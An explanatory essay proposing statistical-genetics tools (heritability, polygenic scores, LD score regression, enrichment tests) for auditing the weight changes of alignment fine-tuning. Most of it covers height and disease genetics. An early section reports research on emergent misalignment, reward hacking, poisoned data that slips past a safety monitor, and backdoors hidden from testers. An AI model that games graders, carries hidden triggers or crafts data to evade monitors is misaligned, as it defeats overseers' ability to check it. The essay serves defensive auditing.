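# Auditing the weight changes of alignment fine-tuning with polygenic statistics

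## What fine-tuning changes, and why genetics might help

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned a general skill. A language model has learned to predict text, and developers fine-tune it into an assistant that follows instructions, refuses certain requests and keeps a certain tone. Fine-tuning aimed more at good conduct than at new abilities is called alignment fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes numbers inside the network, often a great many of them by a tiny amount each, and nobody can read through the changes and see what the model learned.

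Human geneticists have faced a roughly similar problem for a century. Height depends on thousands of small DNA differences between people, and hardly any of them has much effect alone. Geneticists call such a trait polygenic, and they can study it with statistical methods that don't require knowing what each difference does. Those methods might also help someone audit a fine-tuned model, though so far this is mostly a proposal.

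### Weights, training and the weight difference

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Neural networks have anywhere from millions to trillions of them (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). A prompt enters the model as lists of numbers, and each layer combines them with its weights and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. Activations vary with the prompt, while the weights change only with further training.

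During training, a program measures how far the model's output is from the target. It then computes, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight went up slightly (this slope is the gradient), and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Developers first do this on an enormous body of text to produce the base model. *Inherited Weights* (2026) calls all the models that share a pretrained ancestor a "family", and attributes most of a model's knowledge to that ancestor. According to the paper, fine-tuning mostly teaches format and usually changes only a small fraction of the information in the parameters.

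In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. In preference training, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be another network or a program that checks whether some code runs. Developers often use several of these methods in a row, so the final change in the weights combines their effects.

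Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer by keeping the base weights fixed and adding a trainable adapter to some of the weight matrices. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapter is a product BA, where B is d by r, A is r by k, and the rank r is small. The model then computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable parameters. The product BA is the same size as W and usually has few zero entries, so adding it changes nearly all 16.8 million entries, though not independently of one another.

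An auditor computes the exact weight difference by subtracting each parameter of the base model from the corresponding parameter of the fine-tuned model. For a LoRA model, the difference equals BA in the matrices that have an adapter and zero everywhere else. The subtraction requires both sets of weights, so outsiders can't do it when a lab keeps its models closed.

### What an auditor wants to know

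An auditor here is anyone who has to vouch for a fine-tuned model, such as a safety team inside a lab or a company about to deploy a model it downloaded. Auditors want to know what fine-tuning changed, both in the network and in how it behaves, and whether it added anything nobody requested. They also want to know how much of a behaviour is explained by the changes they have found. If a colleague attributes the model's new refusals to one layer, for example, that layer might explain nine tenths of them or a twentieth.

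In a well-known example of the last worry, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to prompts unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it under a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with just a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, and in models as small as half a billion parameters.

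Reading the training data is worthwhile, but data that looks harmless can still misalign a model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude write training data that passed a safety monitor but still misaligned a small research model. They deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor.

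Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that the same examples can do almost nothing in one training set and cause harm in another. They trained a small model only on transcripts of reward hacking, which means gaming the grader instead of doing the task. It gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much as it had before the training. When they diluted the bad transcripts with clean ones, so that only a fifth of the data was bad, the rate rose to 16% if the model was given the kind of system prompt that had accompanied the bad examples. Vetting the examples one at a time would not have revealed the increase.

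Testing the finished model can also miss backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so a tester who never uses the trigger won't see it. The weight difference must contain the backdoor whether or not the tester finds the trigger, but the difference is hard to interpret.

### Traits with thousands of causes

In genetics, a trait is any measurable property of a person. A variant is a position in the genome where people differ, and common single-letter variants are called SNPs. After Mendel's work was rediscovered in 1900, early geneticists concentrated on mutations with large effects, while the rival biometricians measured traits that vary smoothly. *The "New Synthesis"* (Barton, 2022) describes a bitter dispute that lasted into the middle of the century, although the answer was available early.

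R. A. Fisher showed in 1918 that Mendel's discrete genes would produce the correlations between relatives observed in traits like height, provided that many genetic factors contribute along with non-genetic ones. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* credits him with the mathematics for splitting variation into its causes. *Singular effect of linkage on long-term genetic gain in Fisher's infinitesimal model* sets out the formal version of the model, in which M genes each add their own contribution to the trait and M then goes to infinity. For example, if 10,000 independent variants contribute equally to the genetic part of a trait, each accounts for 0.01% of that part. A study would need an enormous number of people to distinguish any one variant's effect from zero, even though the variants together account for the entire genetic part.

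Modern data fit this picture rather well. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests each variant for association with a trait across many people. Barton reports that for most traits these studies find very many SNPs, but even the largest cannot attribute most of the variance to specific ones. Boyle and colleagues went further and proposed an omnigenic model, in which core genes with a direct role explain some of the variance, but most of it comes from small effects across the genome, or at least the part active in the relevant tissue.

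Geneticists responded by working with totals. SNP heritability is the share of a trait's variance, in a given population, that the measured variants together account for if their effects add. A polygenic score predicts a person's trait by summing their variants, each weighted by its estimated effect. Enrichment is a category's share of the total effect divided by its share of the variants, so a value of 5 means that the category contributes five times as much as its share of the variants would suggest. Geneticists can estimate all three without knowing which variants matter or why. Cattle breeders had hoped to find the genes behind milk yield and manipulate them, but there were far too many, so they switched to predicting yield from markers across the whole genome. According to Barton, this doubled the rate at which mean milk yield improves.

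That is more encouraging for an auditor who only needs prediction than for one who wants an explanation. Barton raises the possibility that biological function is itself diffuse and need not run through identifiable pathways. He also notes that some traits, such as pigmentation and pesticide resistance, depend on a few major genes. Fine-tuned behaviours may well include both kinds. In experiments on four language models, training against toxicity spread the change over all the neurons, but this may not hold for every behaviour.

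### The correspondence, and where it is weak

The proposal is to treat a fine-tuned model as a geneticist treats a person.

| In human genetics | In a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Person | Model |
| Variant | Change in one parameter |
| Trait, such as height | Behaviour score, such as toxicity |
| Gene category, such as genes active in the brain | Network component, such as a layer |

There is some mathematics behind it. Write Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on for the entries of the weight difference, and g₁, g₂ and so on for the gradient of the behaviour score with respect to each parameter, taken at the base model. For small changes, calculus gives

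score of fine-tuned model ≈ score of base model + g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + …

Each product gᵢΔᵢ is the first-order effect of one parameter's change. The sum, like a polygenic score, is made up of many small terms. Both rely on additivity, the assumption that the joint effect of many changes equals the sum of their separate effects. Barton points out that Fisher's model still holds with a good deal of interaction between genes, as long as the variation in the population is small compared with what could evolve. Something similar may hold for a model that fine-tuning has not moved far from its base, but this is a guess that needs testing.

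The correspondence is weakest in three places. First, an auditor usually has one model and no population, while heritability describes differences among individuals. The essay *Heritability* points out that if everyone had the same DNA, eye colour would vary much less, height somewhat less, and native language exactly as much as it does now. With a single model there is no variation to divide up, so heritability is undefined. An auditor could make a population by producing many reference fine-tunes, which are ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same base model. They need the same base because separately pretrained networks have no common numbering of neurons, which makes comparing them weight by weight meaningless. The result would then depend on which fine-tunes the auditor chose to make, and parameters would still far outnumber models. Even a thousand versions of a billion-parameter model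 leave a million parameters for every model.

Parameters also have no agreed functional labels. A geneticist can look up which genes are active in brain tissue and check whether the effects for schizophrenia concentrate there. A network's layers and other components come from its architecture, and nobody has a catalogue of what each one does. *Model Medicine* (2026) says that nothing in the structure separates parameters for basic linguistic competence from those for specialised knowledge, and Braun and colleagues still treat the structure that parameters learn as an open question. Researchers are still looking for better units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) groups neurons by their joint effect on the model's next word, but many prompts remain unexplained. Whether a change counts as "polygenic" also depends on the unit.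 The rank-1 adapter of Turner and colleagues can change every parameter in a matrix, but it does so along a single direction.

An auditor can also experiment freely on a model, setting any group of weights back to its base values and measuring the behaviour again. *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (2025) explains that researchers can sometimes manipulate an animal's genome and observe the result, but that doing so in people is infeasible and unethical, so human geneticists rely on associations in large datasets. Much of their toolkit exists to correct for the problems this creates, such as linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between variants that makes one variant's association reflect its neighbours' effects, and population stratification, the confounding that arises when groups differ in both ancestry and environment.

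Being able to change weights directly helps the auditor but weakens the case for genetic methods, because estimating an effect from correlations makes little sense when one can produce it directly. These methods remain relevant mainly because of scale. Nobody can reset a billion parameters one at a time, let alone in combinations, and a single small change may shift a behaviour score by less than the measurement noise.

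### What researchers have tried

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have applied GWAS, heritability estimation and polygenic scores together to the weights of a fine-tuned language model. In related earlier work, Thomas and colleagues (2015) simulated populations of small neural networks learning to form the past tense, gave them artificial genes that influenced how well they learned, and ran association analyses between genes and behaviour. Because they had built the mechanism themselves, they could check whether the associations accurately reflected it. However, their artificial genes influenced learning ability, and they did not treat the learned weights as the genome.

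Two other papers borrow the vocabulary of genetics, but neither starts from the weight difference. *LLM DNA* defines a model's "DNA" as a compact representation of its behaviour and uses it to trace which models descend from which. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) follows the inheritance and mutation of traits, mainly licence, language and task, across about two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

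Most work connecting the two fields has instead brought neural networks into genetics. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* aims to make a two-layer network trained on simulated genetic data as readable as a geneticist's linear model. The interpretability company Goodfire used the internals of Evo 2, a large network trained on DNA sequences, to predict the effects of 4.2 million human variants and to propose explanations for them.

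In *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024) searched for genetic variants linked to schizophrenia. They trained ten networks to distinguish 1,814 Estonian patients from 7,325 controls using 290,522 SNPs. They then scored each SNP with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one and multiplies it by the difference between the two. To judge which scores were higher than chance, they trained more networks on shuffled diagnoses. An auditor could in principle apply integrated gradients to weights instead of SNPs, following a path from the base model to the fine-tuned one.

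The networks' strongest signal was on chromosome 11, in a region that earlier work had linked to bipolar disorder. Two conventional association analyses of the same people found nothing significant, and their top-ranked positions did not overlap with the networks'. Yelmen and colleagues suggest that the networks may have picked up interactions that linear methods miss. But plain logistic regression predicted who had the diagnosis slightly better than the networks did. Because the true causes in the real patients were unknown, the researchers could not tell which method's top-ranked positions were right.

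## Human height: measuring and predicting a trait with thousands of small effects

Height is an easier test case than schizophrenia for methods that add up small effects. Researchers can record it with a tape measure, so they have data on millions of people. Even before anyone could read much DNA, they also had a rough estimate of its heritability against which to check new methods. Comparisons of relatives had put heritability, the share of the variance in height due to genetic differences, at about 80%, according to Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*.

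### The missing heritability

The first GWAS of height fell far short of it. For each SNP, the researchers counted how many copies of one version a person carried (0, 1 or 2) and fitted a straight line through the data:

height = average + a × (number of copies) + everything else

They then tested whether the slope a differed from zero. With a million tests, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50,000 false hits, so geneticists normally accept a SNP only if chance alone would give such a strong result less than once in 20 million tests.

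By around 2010, studies of tens of thousands of people had found about 50 SNPs that passed the significance threshold and together explained about 5% of the variance. A larger analysis of more than 180,000 people found 180 locations in the genome that explained just over 10%. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* puts the largest single contribution at 0.11% of the variance. Two copies of the version of a SNP that increases height typically made someone less than 1 cm taller than two copies of the other version, while the standard deviation of height is about 7 cm.

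Geneticists called the shortfall "missing heritability" and proposed several explanations, including rare mutations, interactions between genes, and inherited chemical marks on the DNA. Yang and colleagues suspected that most of the relevant variation was already in the data, spread over so many SNPs that hardly any of them could pass the threshold.

### Estimating the total without finding the parts

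To test this, they dropped the threshold and put all the SNPs into one additive model. For each person,

y = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + e

Here y is the person's height measured from the average, each x is a SNP count rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, each β is that SNP's effect, and e is everything else. Yang and colleagues had 294,831 SNPs and 3,925 people, or about 75 unknown effects per person, so they could not estimate each effect separately. Instead, they treated the effects as random draws with mean 0 and a common variance, and estimated only that variance.

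If the M SNPs together contribute a genetic variance Vg, each effect has variance Vg/M. Now stack everyone's heights into a list y and everyone's SNP counts into a table X with one row per person. The model becomes y = Xβ + e, and the variances and covariances of the heights are

Var(y) = XXᵀ·Vg/M + I·Ve = K·Vg + I·Ve, where K = XXᵀ/M

Each entry of K measures the genetic similarity between two people. It is positive if they are more similar than a typical pair and negative if they are less similar. I is the identity matrix, because each person's e is independent of everyone else's. The formula implies that two people's heights should covary by their entry in K times Vg. A computer can search for the values of Vg and Ve that best fit the observed heights, and SNP heritability is then Vg/(Vg + Ve).

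A cruder version of the method makes it easier to see what is going on. For two people with similarity K, the expected squared difference in height is about

2(Vg + Ve) − 2K·Vg

so plotting squared differences against K should give a downward-sloping line. Yang and colleagues' line had an intercept of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01. Halving both gives a total variance of 0.99 and a genetic variance of 0.505, for a heritability of 51%. Their more precise estimate, which used the full likelihood, was 45%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points.

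They had removed anyone whose similarity to another participant exceeded 0.025, roughly the level of distant cousins. Close relatives often share a home and a diet as well as DNA, and the method would have counted the effects of that shared environment as genetic. Going from K = 0 to K = 0.02 lowers the expected squared difference by only about 1%, which is too small to detect in a single pair but can be detected across the 7.7 million pairs that 3,925 people make.

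So the data had already contained most of the heritability that SNPs could explain. *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* later estimated this heritability at 44.7% in 14,419 African Americans, but cautioned that undetected distant relatives in such samples might bias the method.

That still left a gap between 45% and 80%. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a measured SNP is usually only near the variant that affects height, and in imperfect linkage disequilibrium with it. Correcting for this gave 54%. If the variants that affect height are also rarer than the SNPs on a standard chip, the estimate could rise to 84%, but its standard error of 16 points made it too uncertain to count as a finding.

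Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since tested the idea directly with whole-genome sequencing, in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*. They used 40 million variants, some found in only about one in 10,000 copies of the genome, from 347,630 people in UK Biobank, a British research database. They estimated the heritability of height at 70.9%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. The estimate from relatives in the same database was 88.2%. Across 34 traits, the sequenced variants captured an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. Extremely rare variants and large rearrangements of DNA might explain the rest, or the estimates from relatives might be too high.

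Commentators have interpreted these results differently. The blog post *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that comparisons of relatives mix heritability with an unknown amount of environmental confounding, and notes that three newer methods all give an average heritability of about 30% across traits. According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, both camps agree that the sequencing study settles the debate but disagree about what it shows.

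A small standard error doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. When Wainschtein and colleagues applied a version of the cruder pairwise method to the same genomes, they got 86.2% for height, with a standard error of only 1 point. The difference seems to come mainly from assortative mating. Tall people tend to have children with tall people, so height-raising variants become correlated even when they are on different chromosomes. After they adjusted for this, the estimate fell to 70.2%.

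In principle, an auditor could use the same equation on a collection of reference fine-tunes. K would measure how similar two models' weight differences are, and y would be a behaviour score. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis. The method doesn't need more models than parameters, but it might still need a lot of models. The standard error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of individuals, so with 1,000 people Yang and colleagues would have had a standard error of about 33 points, too large to be useful. Estimates for models might be more precise if their weight differences vary more in similarity than strangers' genomes do.

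### Locating the effects

To locate the effects rather than just measure their total, geneticists went back to testing SNPs one at a time, with far more people. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined 281 studies of 5.4 million people. They also reanalysed three earlier studies and two subsets of their own data, which shows how the hits accumulated.

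| People in the analysis | SNPs passing the threshold | Share of the genome near those SNPs |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 242,000 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 696,000 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1.6 million | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2.5 million | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 5.4 million | 12,111 | 21% |

The 12,111 SNPs fall into 7,209 separate stretches of DNA. Yengo and colleagues used the variance-component method to estimate heritability separately inside and outside those stretches. The stretches accounted for essentially all the SNP heritability of height in people of European ancestry and more than 90% in the other groups. To test whether any fifth of the genome would explain as much, the researchers repeated the analysis around randomly chosen SNPs with similar properties, and those regions explained only about 27%. Effects on body-mass index were not particularly concentrated in the height regions.

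The map is a real success, but it still covers a fifth of the genome, and it doesn't identify the variant responsible in each stretch or the gene it acts through. Up to 31% of the SNPs are more than 50,000 DNA letters from any gene. Some locations make biological sense. The densest cluster, with 25 separate signals, is near *ACAN*, where mutations can cause short stature. Yengo and colleagues still describe getting from variants to genes and mechanisms as a key bottleneck.

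### Predicting height with a polygenic score

Prediction doesn't have to wait for the mechanism. A polygenic score simply puts estimated effects b into the additive model:

score = x₁b₁ + x₂b₂ + …

Geneticists usually report the accuracy of a polygenic score as R², the squared correlation between score and trait in people whose data were not used to estimate the effects. The maximum possible R² is the SNP heritability, h², and errors in the estimated effects keep the actual R² below it.

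A short calculation shows by how much. Neighbouring SNPs are correlated, so the genome behaves as if it had some smaller number Mₑ of independent effects. Scale the trait to have variance 1. With N people in the GWAS, each estimated effect equals the true effect plus noise with variance of about 1/N. The noise is unrelated to a new person's height, so the covariance between score and height is simply h². But it does make the scores themselves more variable, and their variance becomes h² + Mₑ/N. The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by both variances:

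R² = (h²)² / (h² + Mₑ/N) = h² / (1 + Mₑ/(N·h²))

If h² = 0.5, Mₑ = 60,000 and N = 100,000, then N·h² is 50,000, Mₑ/(N·h²) is 1.2, and R² is 0.5/2.2, or about 0.23. That is less than half of 0.5, the R² of a perfect score and the limit at any sample size. R² would be only about 0.04 with 10,000 people and about 0.45 with a million. The same reasoning applies when the individuals are models and the effects belong to weights, though Mₑ is then unknown.

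Real height scores come fairly close to this. The best score in Yengo and colleagues' study used about 1.1 million SNPs and reached an R² of 44.7% in people of European ancestry. With the same h² and Mₑ, the formula predicts about 49% for a score built from the same data, which came from roughly 4 million Europeans. Some gap is expected because the formula assumes one uniform population, while the real data came from many studies.

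The average height of a person's parents predicts that person's height about as well as the polygenic score does, explaining 43.8% of the variance. Combining the two raises this to 55.2%, because the score can also distinguish between siblings, who have the same parental average.

Selecting only the SNPs that pass a strict threshold also tends to exaggerate their effects, even though each estimate is unbiased before selection. This is called the winner's curse. Suppose a SNP's true effect is 4 standard errors and the threshold is about 5.45. The SNP will pass only if chance inflates its estimate by at least 1.45 standard errors, which happens about 7% of the time. When it does pass, its estimate averages about 5.9 standard errors, almost 50% larger than the true effect.

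Geneticists correct for the overestimation of effects selected for being large by shrinking the estimates statistically or by measuring the effects again in new people. Yengo and colleagues checked their SNPs in 49,160 participants from the Estonian Biobank and found a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of effects. They also kept a group of UK Biobank participants out of the GWAS and reserved them for testing the scores. An auditor who measures a million weight changes and reports the thousand largest effects has the same problem, and should measure those thousand again on new prompts.

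### When ancestry and environment go together

Random errors in the weights of a score mostly cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up. If a score sums 10,000 effects, each with a random error of typical size 1, the error in the total is about 100, the square root of 10,000. Adding a bias of 0.05 in the same direction to every effect shifts the total by 500, even though a bias that size is too small to notice in any single effect.

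Population stratification can produce this kind of bias. Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans, and if diet or health care explains part of the difference, a SNP that has no effect on height but is more common in the north will seem to raise it. Researchers try to correct for this by including principal components in the GWAS. These are the main axes of genetic variation in the sample, and they largely follow ancestry. The correction is usually good enough for judging one SNP, but a score adds up the remaining bias across thousands of SNPs.

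This misled several groups studying whether natural selection had favoured tall people in northern Europe. They found that height-raising variants were more common there than chance changes in frequency would explain, and took this as evidence of selection. Their effect estimates came largely from a consortium that pooled many smaller studies. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg et al., 2019) and *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail et al., 2019) repeated the analysis with estimates from the more uniform UK Biobank, and most of the evidence for selection disappeared. Sohail and colleagues still found a small signal within Britain among the SNPs with the strongest evidence of association with height, and it remained when they estimated effects from siblings.

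Each parent passes on one of two copies of each stretch of DNA at random, so full siblings differ genetically even though they have the same ancestry and usually grow up in the same home. If the sibling with more copies of a variant tends to be taller, stratification can't be the reason. Yengo and colleagues found that their scores explained about 33% of the variance in height between siblings, compared with about 40% in the European population. Height scores therefore clearly capture much more than ancestry, although stratification may have contaminated the evidence for selection.

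Heritability can be harder to estimate for other traits. In Wainschtein and colleagues' data, the estimates for education and for a test of reasoning were too high until the researchers accounted for where in Britain people were born, because principal components had missed some of the fine-scale geography. Parents' influence can also distort the estimates. *How to estimate heritability, a guide for genetic epidemiologists* (Barry, Walker and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of parents with more education-related variants, who may buy more books, which helps their children whether or not the children inherit those variants. The variance-component method counts this as an effect of the children's own DNA.

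Collections of fine-tuned models could easily be stratified too. One developer's models probably share a data mixture, a learning rate and some behaviours, so a weight change that comes from the learning rate could appear to cause the behaviours. An auditor could approximate a sibling design by training pairs of models that differ only in one randomly chosen ingredient. This is only an analogy so far, but the model pairs would cost much less to set up than a study of human families.

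### LD score regression

Many researchers have only the published result for each SNP because privacy rules restrict access to individual genomes. *LD Score Regression Distinguishes Confounding from Polygenicity in Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Bulik-Sullivan, Loh and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to estimate heritability from those results and check for stratification at the same time.

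Their starting point is linkage disequilibrium. Each neighbour adds its own true effect, multiplied by its correlation r with the SNP, to the SNP's measured effect. If the trait and all the SNP counts have variance 1 and each true effect has variance h²/M, the neighbours' and the SNP's own contributions give the measured effect a variance of (h²/M) × l. The quantity l is the SNP's LD score, the sum of r² over all nearby SNPs including itself. Sampling noise adds another 1/N. The usual test statistic, χ² (chi-squared), is N times the squared effect, so its expected value is

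E[χ²] = N·h²·l/M + N·a + 1

The term a is an allowance for confounding.

With N = 100,000, h² = 0.5, M = 1,000,000, l = 100 and a = 0, the first term is 5 and the expected χ² is 6. For a SNP with fewer correlated neighbours (l = 20), the expected χ² is 2. Confounding with a = 0.00001 raises both values by 1, to 7 and 3. This moves the intercept of the line relating expected χ² to l from 1 to 2, but the slope is still 0.05, and multiplying it by M/N recovers the heritability of 0.5. So if confounding affects all SNPs about equally, the slope measures heritability and the rise in the intercept measures confounding.

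Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues tested this on two simulated datasets, one with only stratification and one with only polygenic effects. A standard measure of inflated test statistics was 1.32 in both, but the intercept was 1.30 with stratification and 1.006 with polygenic effects. In real data on height, the average χ² was 1.802 and the intercept was 1.149, so confounding could account for about 19% of the excess over 1. That intercept was the highest among the 24 results they reported. In hindsight it looks like a hint of the trouble with selection on height, although they warned that the intercept can also rise somewhat in large studies without much confounding.

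The method is less reliable when confounding is related to the LD score. Researchers who argued that selection had acted on height had used a version of it, and found that the association between height effects and recent changes in variant frequency grew stronger at higher LD scores, as expected if selection had occurred. But in Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues' simulations, stratification alone had already produced a slope slightly above zero. They thought the likely cause was natural selection elsewhere in the genome, which also changes the frequencies of nearby variants.

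Azriel, Davenport and Schwartzman (2026), in *Consistency of heritability estimation from summary statistics in high-dimensional linear models*, have since proved that the heritability estimate can stay too high however large the sample, even if the intercept is allowed to vary. They considered a sample drawn equally from two populations that differ in DNA and environment. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches h² plus an error. The error equals the share of trait variance due to the environmental difference, divided by the average share of SNP variance due to the difference between the populations. If those shares are 1% and 5%, the estimate is too high by 20 percentage points.

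Their proof uses LD scores summed over all SNPs and a reference sample with the same mixture of populations. Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues summed correlations only within a short stretch around each SNP, so the error may well be smaller in practice. Even so, it seems unwise to treat a slope from LD score regression as free of confounding just because the intercept was allowed to vary.

Azriel and colleagues also identify two conditions that LD score regression needs even without stratification: no small group of variants dominates the trait, and correlations don't extend throughout the genome. Human DNA mostly satisfies the second condition because shuffling between generations breaks up correlations between distant variants. Neural networks have no such process, so if reference fine-tunes of a base model mostly move along a few shared directions, changes in distant weights will be strongly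 correlated across models and the method could give badly misleading answers. Researchers would need to check for this before adapting it.

### Scores that don't travel

A score can also fail because it is used on a different population. Yengo and colleagues' score based on the 12,111 SNPs had an R² of about 40% in people of European ancestry, but only 9.4% in UK Biobank participants of African ancestry.

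The biology of height doesn't appear to differ much between ancestry groups. After correction for the winner's curse, the correlation between SNP effects in different groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. But most SNPs in a score are stand-ins for nearby variants, and a SNP that is a good stand-in in Europeans can be a poor one in a population with different patterns of linkage disequilibrium. Some variants are also common in one population but rare in another. Yengo and colleagues estimated that these differences in linkage disequilibrium and variant frequency could explain up to about 84% of the loss in accuracy between European and African ancestries.

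More data from the original population therefore has limited benefit for prediction in other populations. A score from European data, with 9,863 SNPs, had an R² of 5.9% and 7.0% in two samples of people with African ancestry. A score from the much smaller African-ancestry GWAS used 453 SNPs and reached 8.5%. Adding 1.5 million more Europeans raised R² by less than 1.3 percentage points in the African and East Asian groups.

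An auditor who fits a behaviour score to one set of fine-tunes would run a similar risk. A weight change might predict toxicity only because, in those models, it usually occurs alongside the changes that cause toxicity, and the two might not occur together under a different training method.

### Lewontin's objection

In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that dividing up variance doesn't show what causes a trait. He gave the example of two people building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each person's contribution by counting the bricks they laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the wall is due to each.

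Suppose a variant increases growth only in children who eat enough protein. In a country where every child does, the variant explains some of the variance in height and diet explains none. The reverse is true in a country where everyone carries the variant but food is scarce, even though the biology is the same. A heritability of 70.9% in Britain therefore places no limit on how much a change in nutrition could alter height. Average heights in many countries rose by several centimetres during the twentieth century, far too quickly for changes in DNA to be responsible.

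Geneticists have largely accepted this point about percentages. Their best reply is that they can still show that particular variants affect height. Siblings inherit variants from their parents at random, so comparing siblings who differ at a variant is close to a randomised experiment. If their heights differ on average, the variant, or something close to it on the chromosome, causes part of the difference. The measured effect is still an average over the diets and other conditions in which those families lived, but that is usually enough to predict height in the same population, and additive scores do predict it well.

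Lewontin's problem still applies to models, even though we can edit their weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes an early layer so that dangerous requests produce a distinctive pattern in the activations, and changes a later layer so that this pattern triggers a refusal. Resetting either layer to its base weights removes the refusal completely. Each change would appear to explain 100% of the behaviour, and there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

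## Crohn's disease and schizophrenia: finding where small effects concentrate

A polygenic score can predict height without revealing anything about bones or hormones. With a disease, researchers usually want to understand the biology too, because a drug has to act on a particular tissue or protein. Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, and schizophrenia, a psychiatric disorder that often involves delusions and hallucinations, are both highly polygenic. By 2014 geneticists had found 108 locations in the genome that passed the significance threshold for schizophrenia, but Pritchard (2018), in *Omnigenic architecture of human complex traits*, attributed only about 10% of the explained variance to them. The rest came from variants too weak to identify individually.

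Enrichment analysis gets around this by testing variants in groups. Suppose 1,000 independent variants each have a true effect half as large as the noise in its estimate. Each has an expected χ² of 1.25, compared with 1 for a variant with no effect, so hardly any will pass the threshold. But their χ² values add up to about 1,250, while 1,000 variants with no effect would total about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45. The group's total is therefore more than five standard deviations higher than expected by chance. The researcher still can't say which of the 1,000 variants matter, but it is informative if they all lie near genes active in immune cells.

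### Testing sets of genes

Aravind Subramanian and colleagues published gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) in 2005 for gene activity data, and geneticists later adapted it to GWAS. The researcher ranks all genes by how strongly they are associated with the trait, then goes down the list keeping a running total. The total rises at each gene in the set and falls at each gene outside it, so it climbs early if the set's genes cluster near the top. The score is the furthest the total gets from zero. To estimate how high a score could be by chance, the researcher shuffles the diagnoses among the people and repeats the calculation many times. Shuffling diagnoses rather than genes preserves the correlations between genes.

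MAGMA is a faster tool built for GWAS data. De Leeuw, Mooij and colleagues (2015), in *MAGMA*, first combine all the SNPs in a gene into one p-value, using a regression that accounts for linkage disequilibrium. They convert each p-value into a z-score, which averages 0 for genes with no association and is higher for genes with more. They can then test a set in either of two ways. In a self-contained test, they check whether the set's average z is above 0. In a competitive test, they fit

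z = β₀ + βₛ·s + error

to all genes, where s is 1 for genes in the set and 0 for the others, and check whether βₛ is above 0. A positive βₛ means that the set is more strongly associated with the trait than the remaining genes are.

For a polygenic trait, the choice of test matters. Suppose the average z across the whole genome is 0.5, because small effects are everywhere, and someone picks 100 genes at random. Their average will also be about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.1 if the genes are independent. The self-contained test then gives a result five standard errors above zero, while the competitive test correctly shows no difference between these genes and the rest. De Leeuw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where randomly placed SNPs explained half the variance of a trait. The competitive test kept its false positives at the intended rate, while the self-contained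 test produced far too many.

Even a competitive test can overstate significance if it treats genes as independent. Genes with related functions sometimes sit side by side on a chromosome, where linkage disequilibrium correlates their z-scores. With 100 genes and an average correlation of 0.05, the standard error of the mean z-score is 0.24 instead of 0.1, so an excess of 0.3 shrinks from three standard errors to about 1.2. MAGMA estimates these correlations and includes them in the regression. It also corrects for gene size. Genes active in the brain tend to be long, and a long gene can contain more variants that affect the trait, so without the correction brain genes could look enriched for almost any polygenic trait.

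*Shared genetic architecture of smoking dependence and Crohn's disease* is a typical application of MAGMA. It analyzed the two conditions together and found 12 gene sets that survived correction for multiple testing. Inflammatory response ranked first, followed by the development of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell.

### Dividing heritability among categories

Many variants that affect disease lie outside genes, in DNA that regulates when genes are active, so a gene-based test can miss them or assign them to the wrong gene. *Partitioning heritability by functional annotation using genome-wide association summary statistics* (Finucane, Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues, 2015) instead extended LD score regression to many categories of DNA at once. LD score regression estimates heritability from how χ² rises with a SNP's LD score.

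Their stratified version splits each SNP's LD score by category. For SNP j and category C, l(j, C) is the sum of r² between SNP j and every SNP in C. The expected test statistic is

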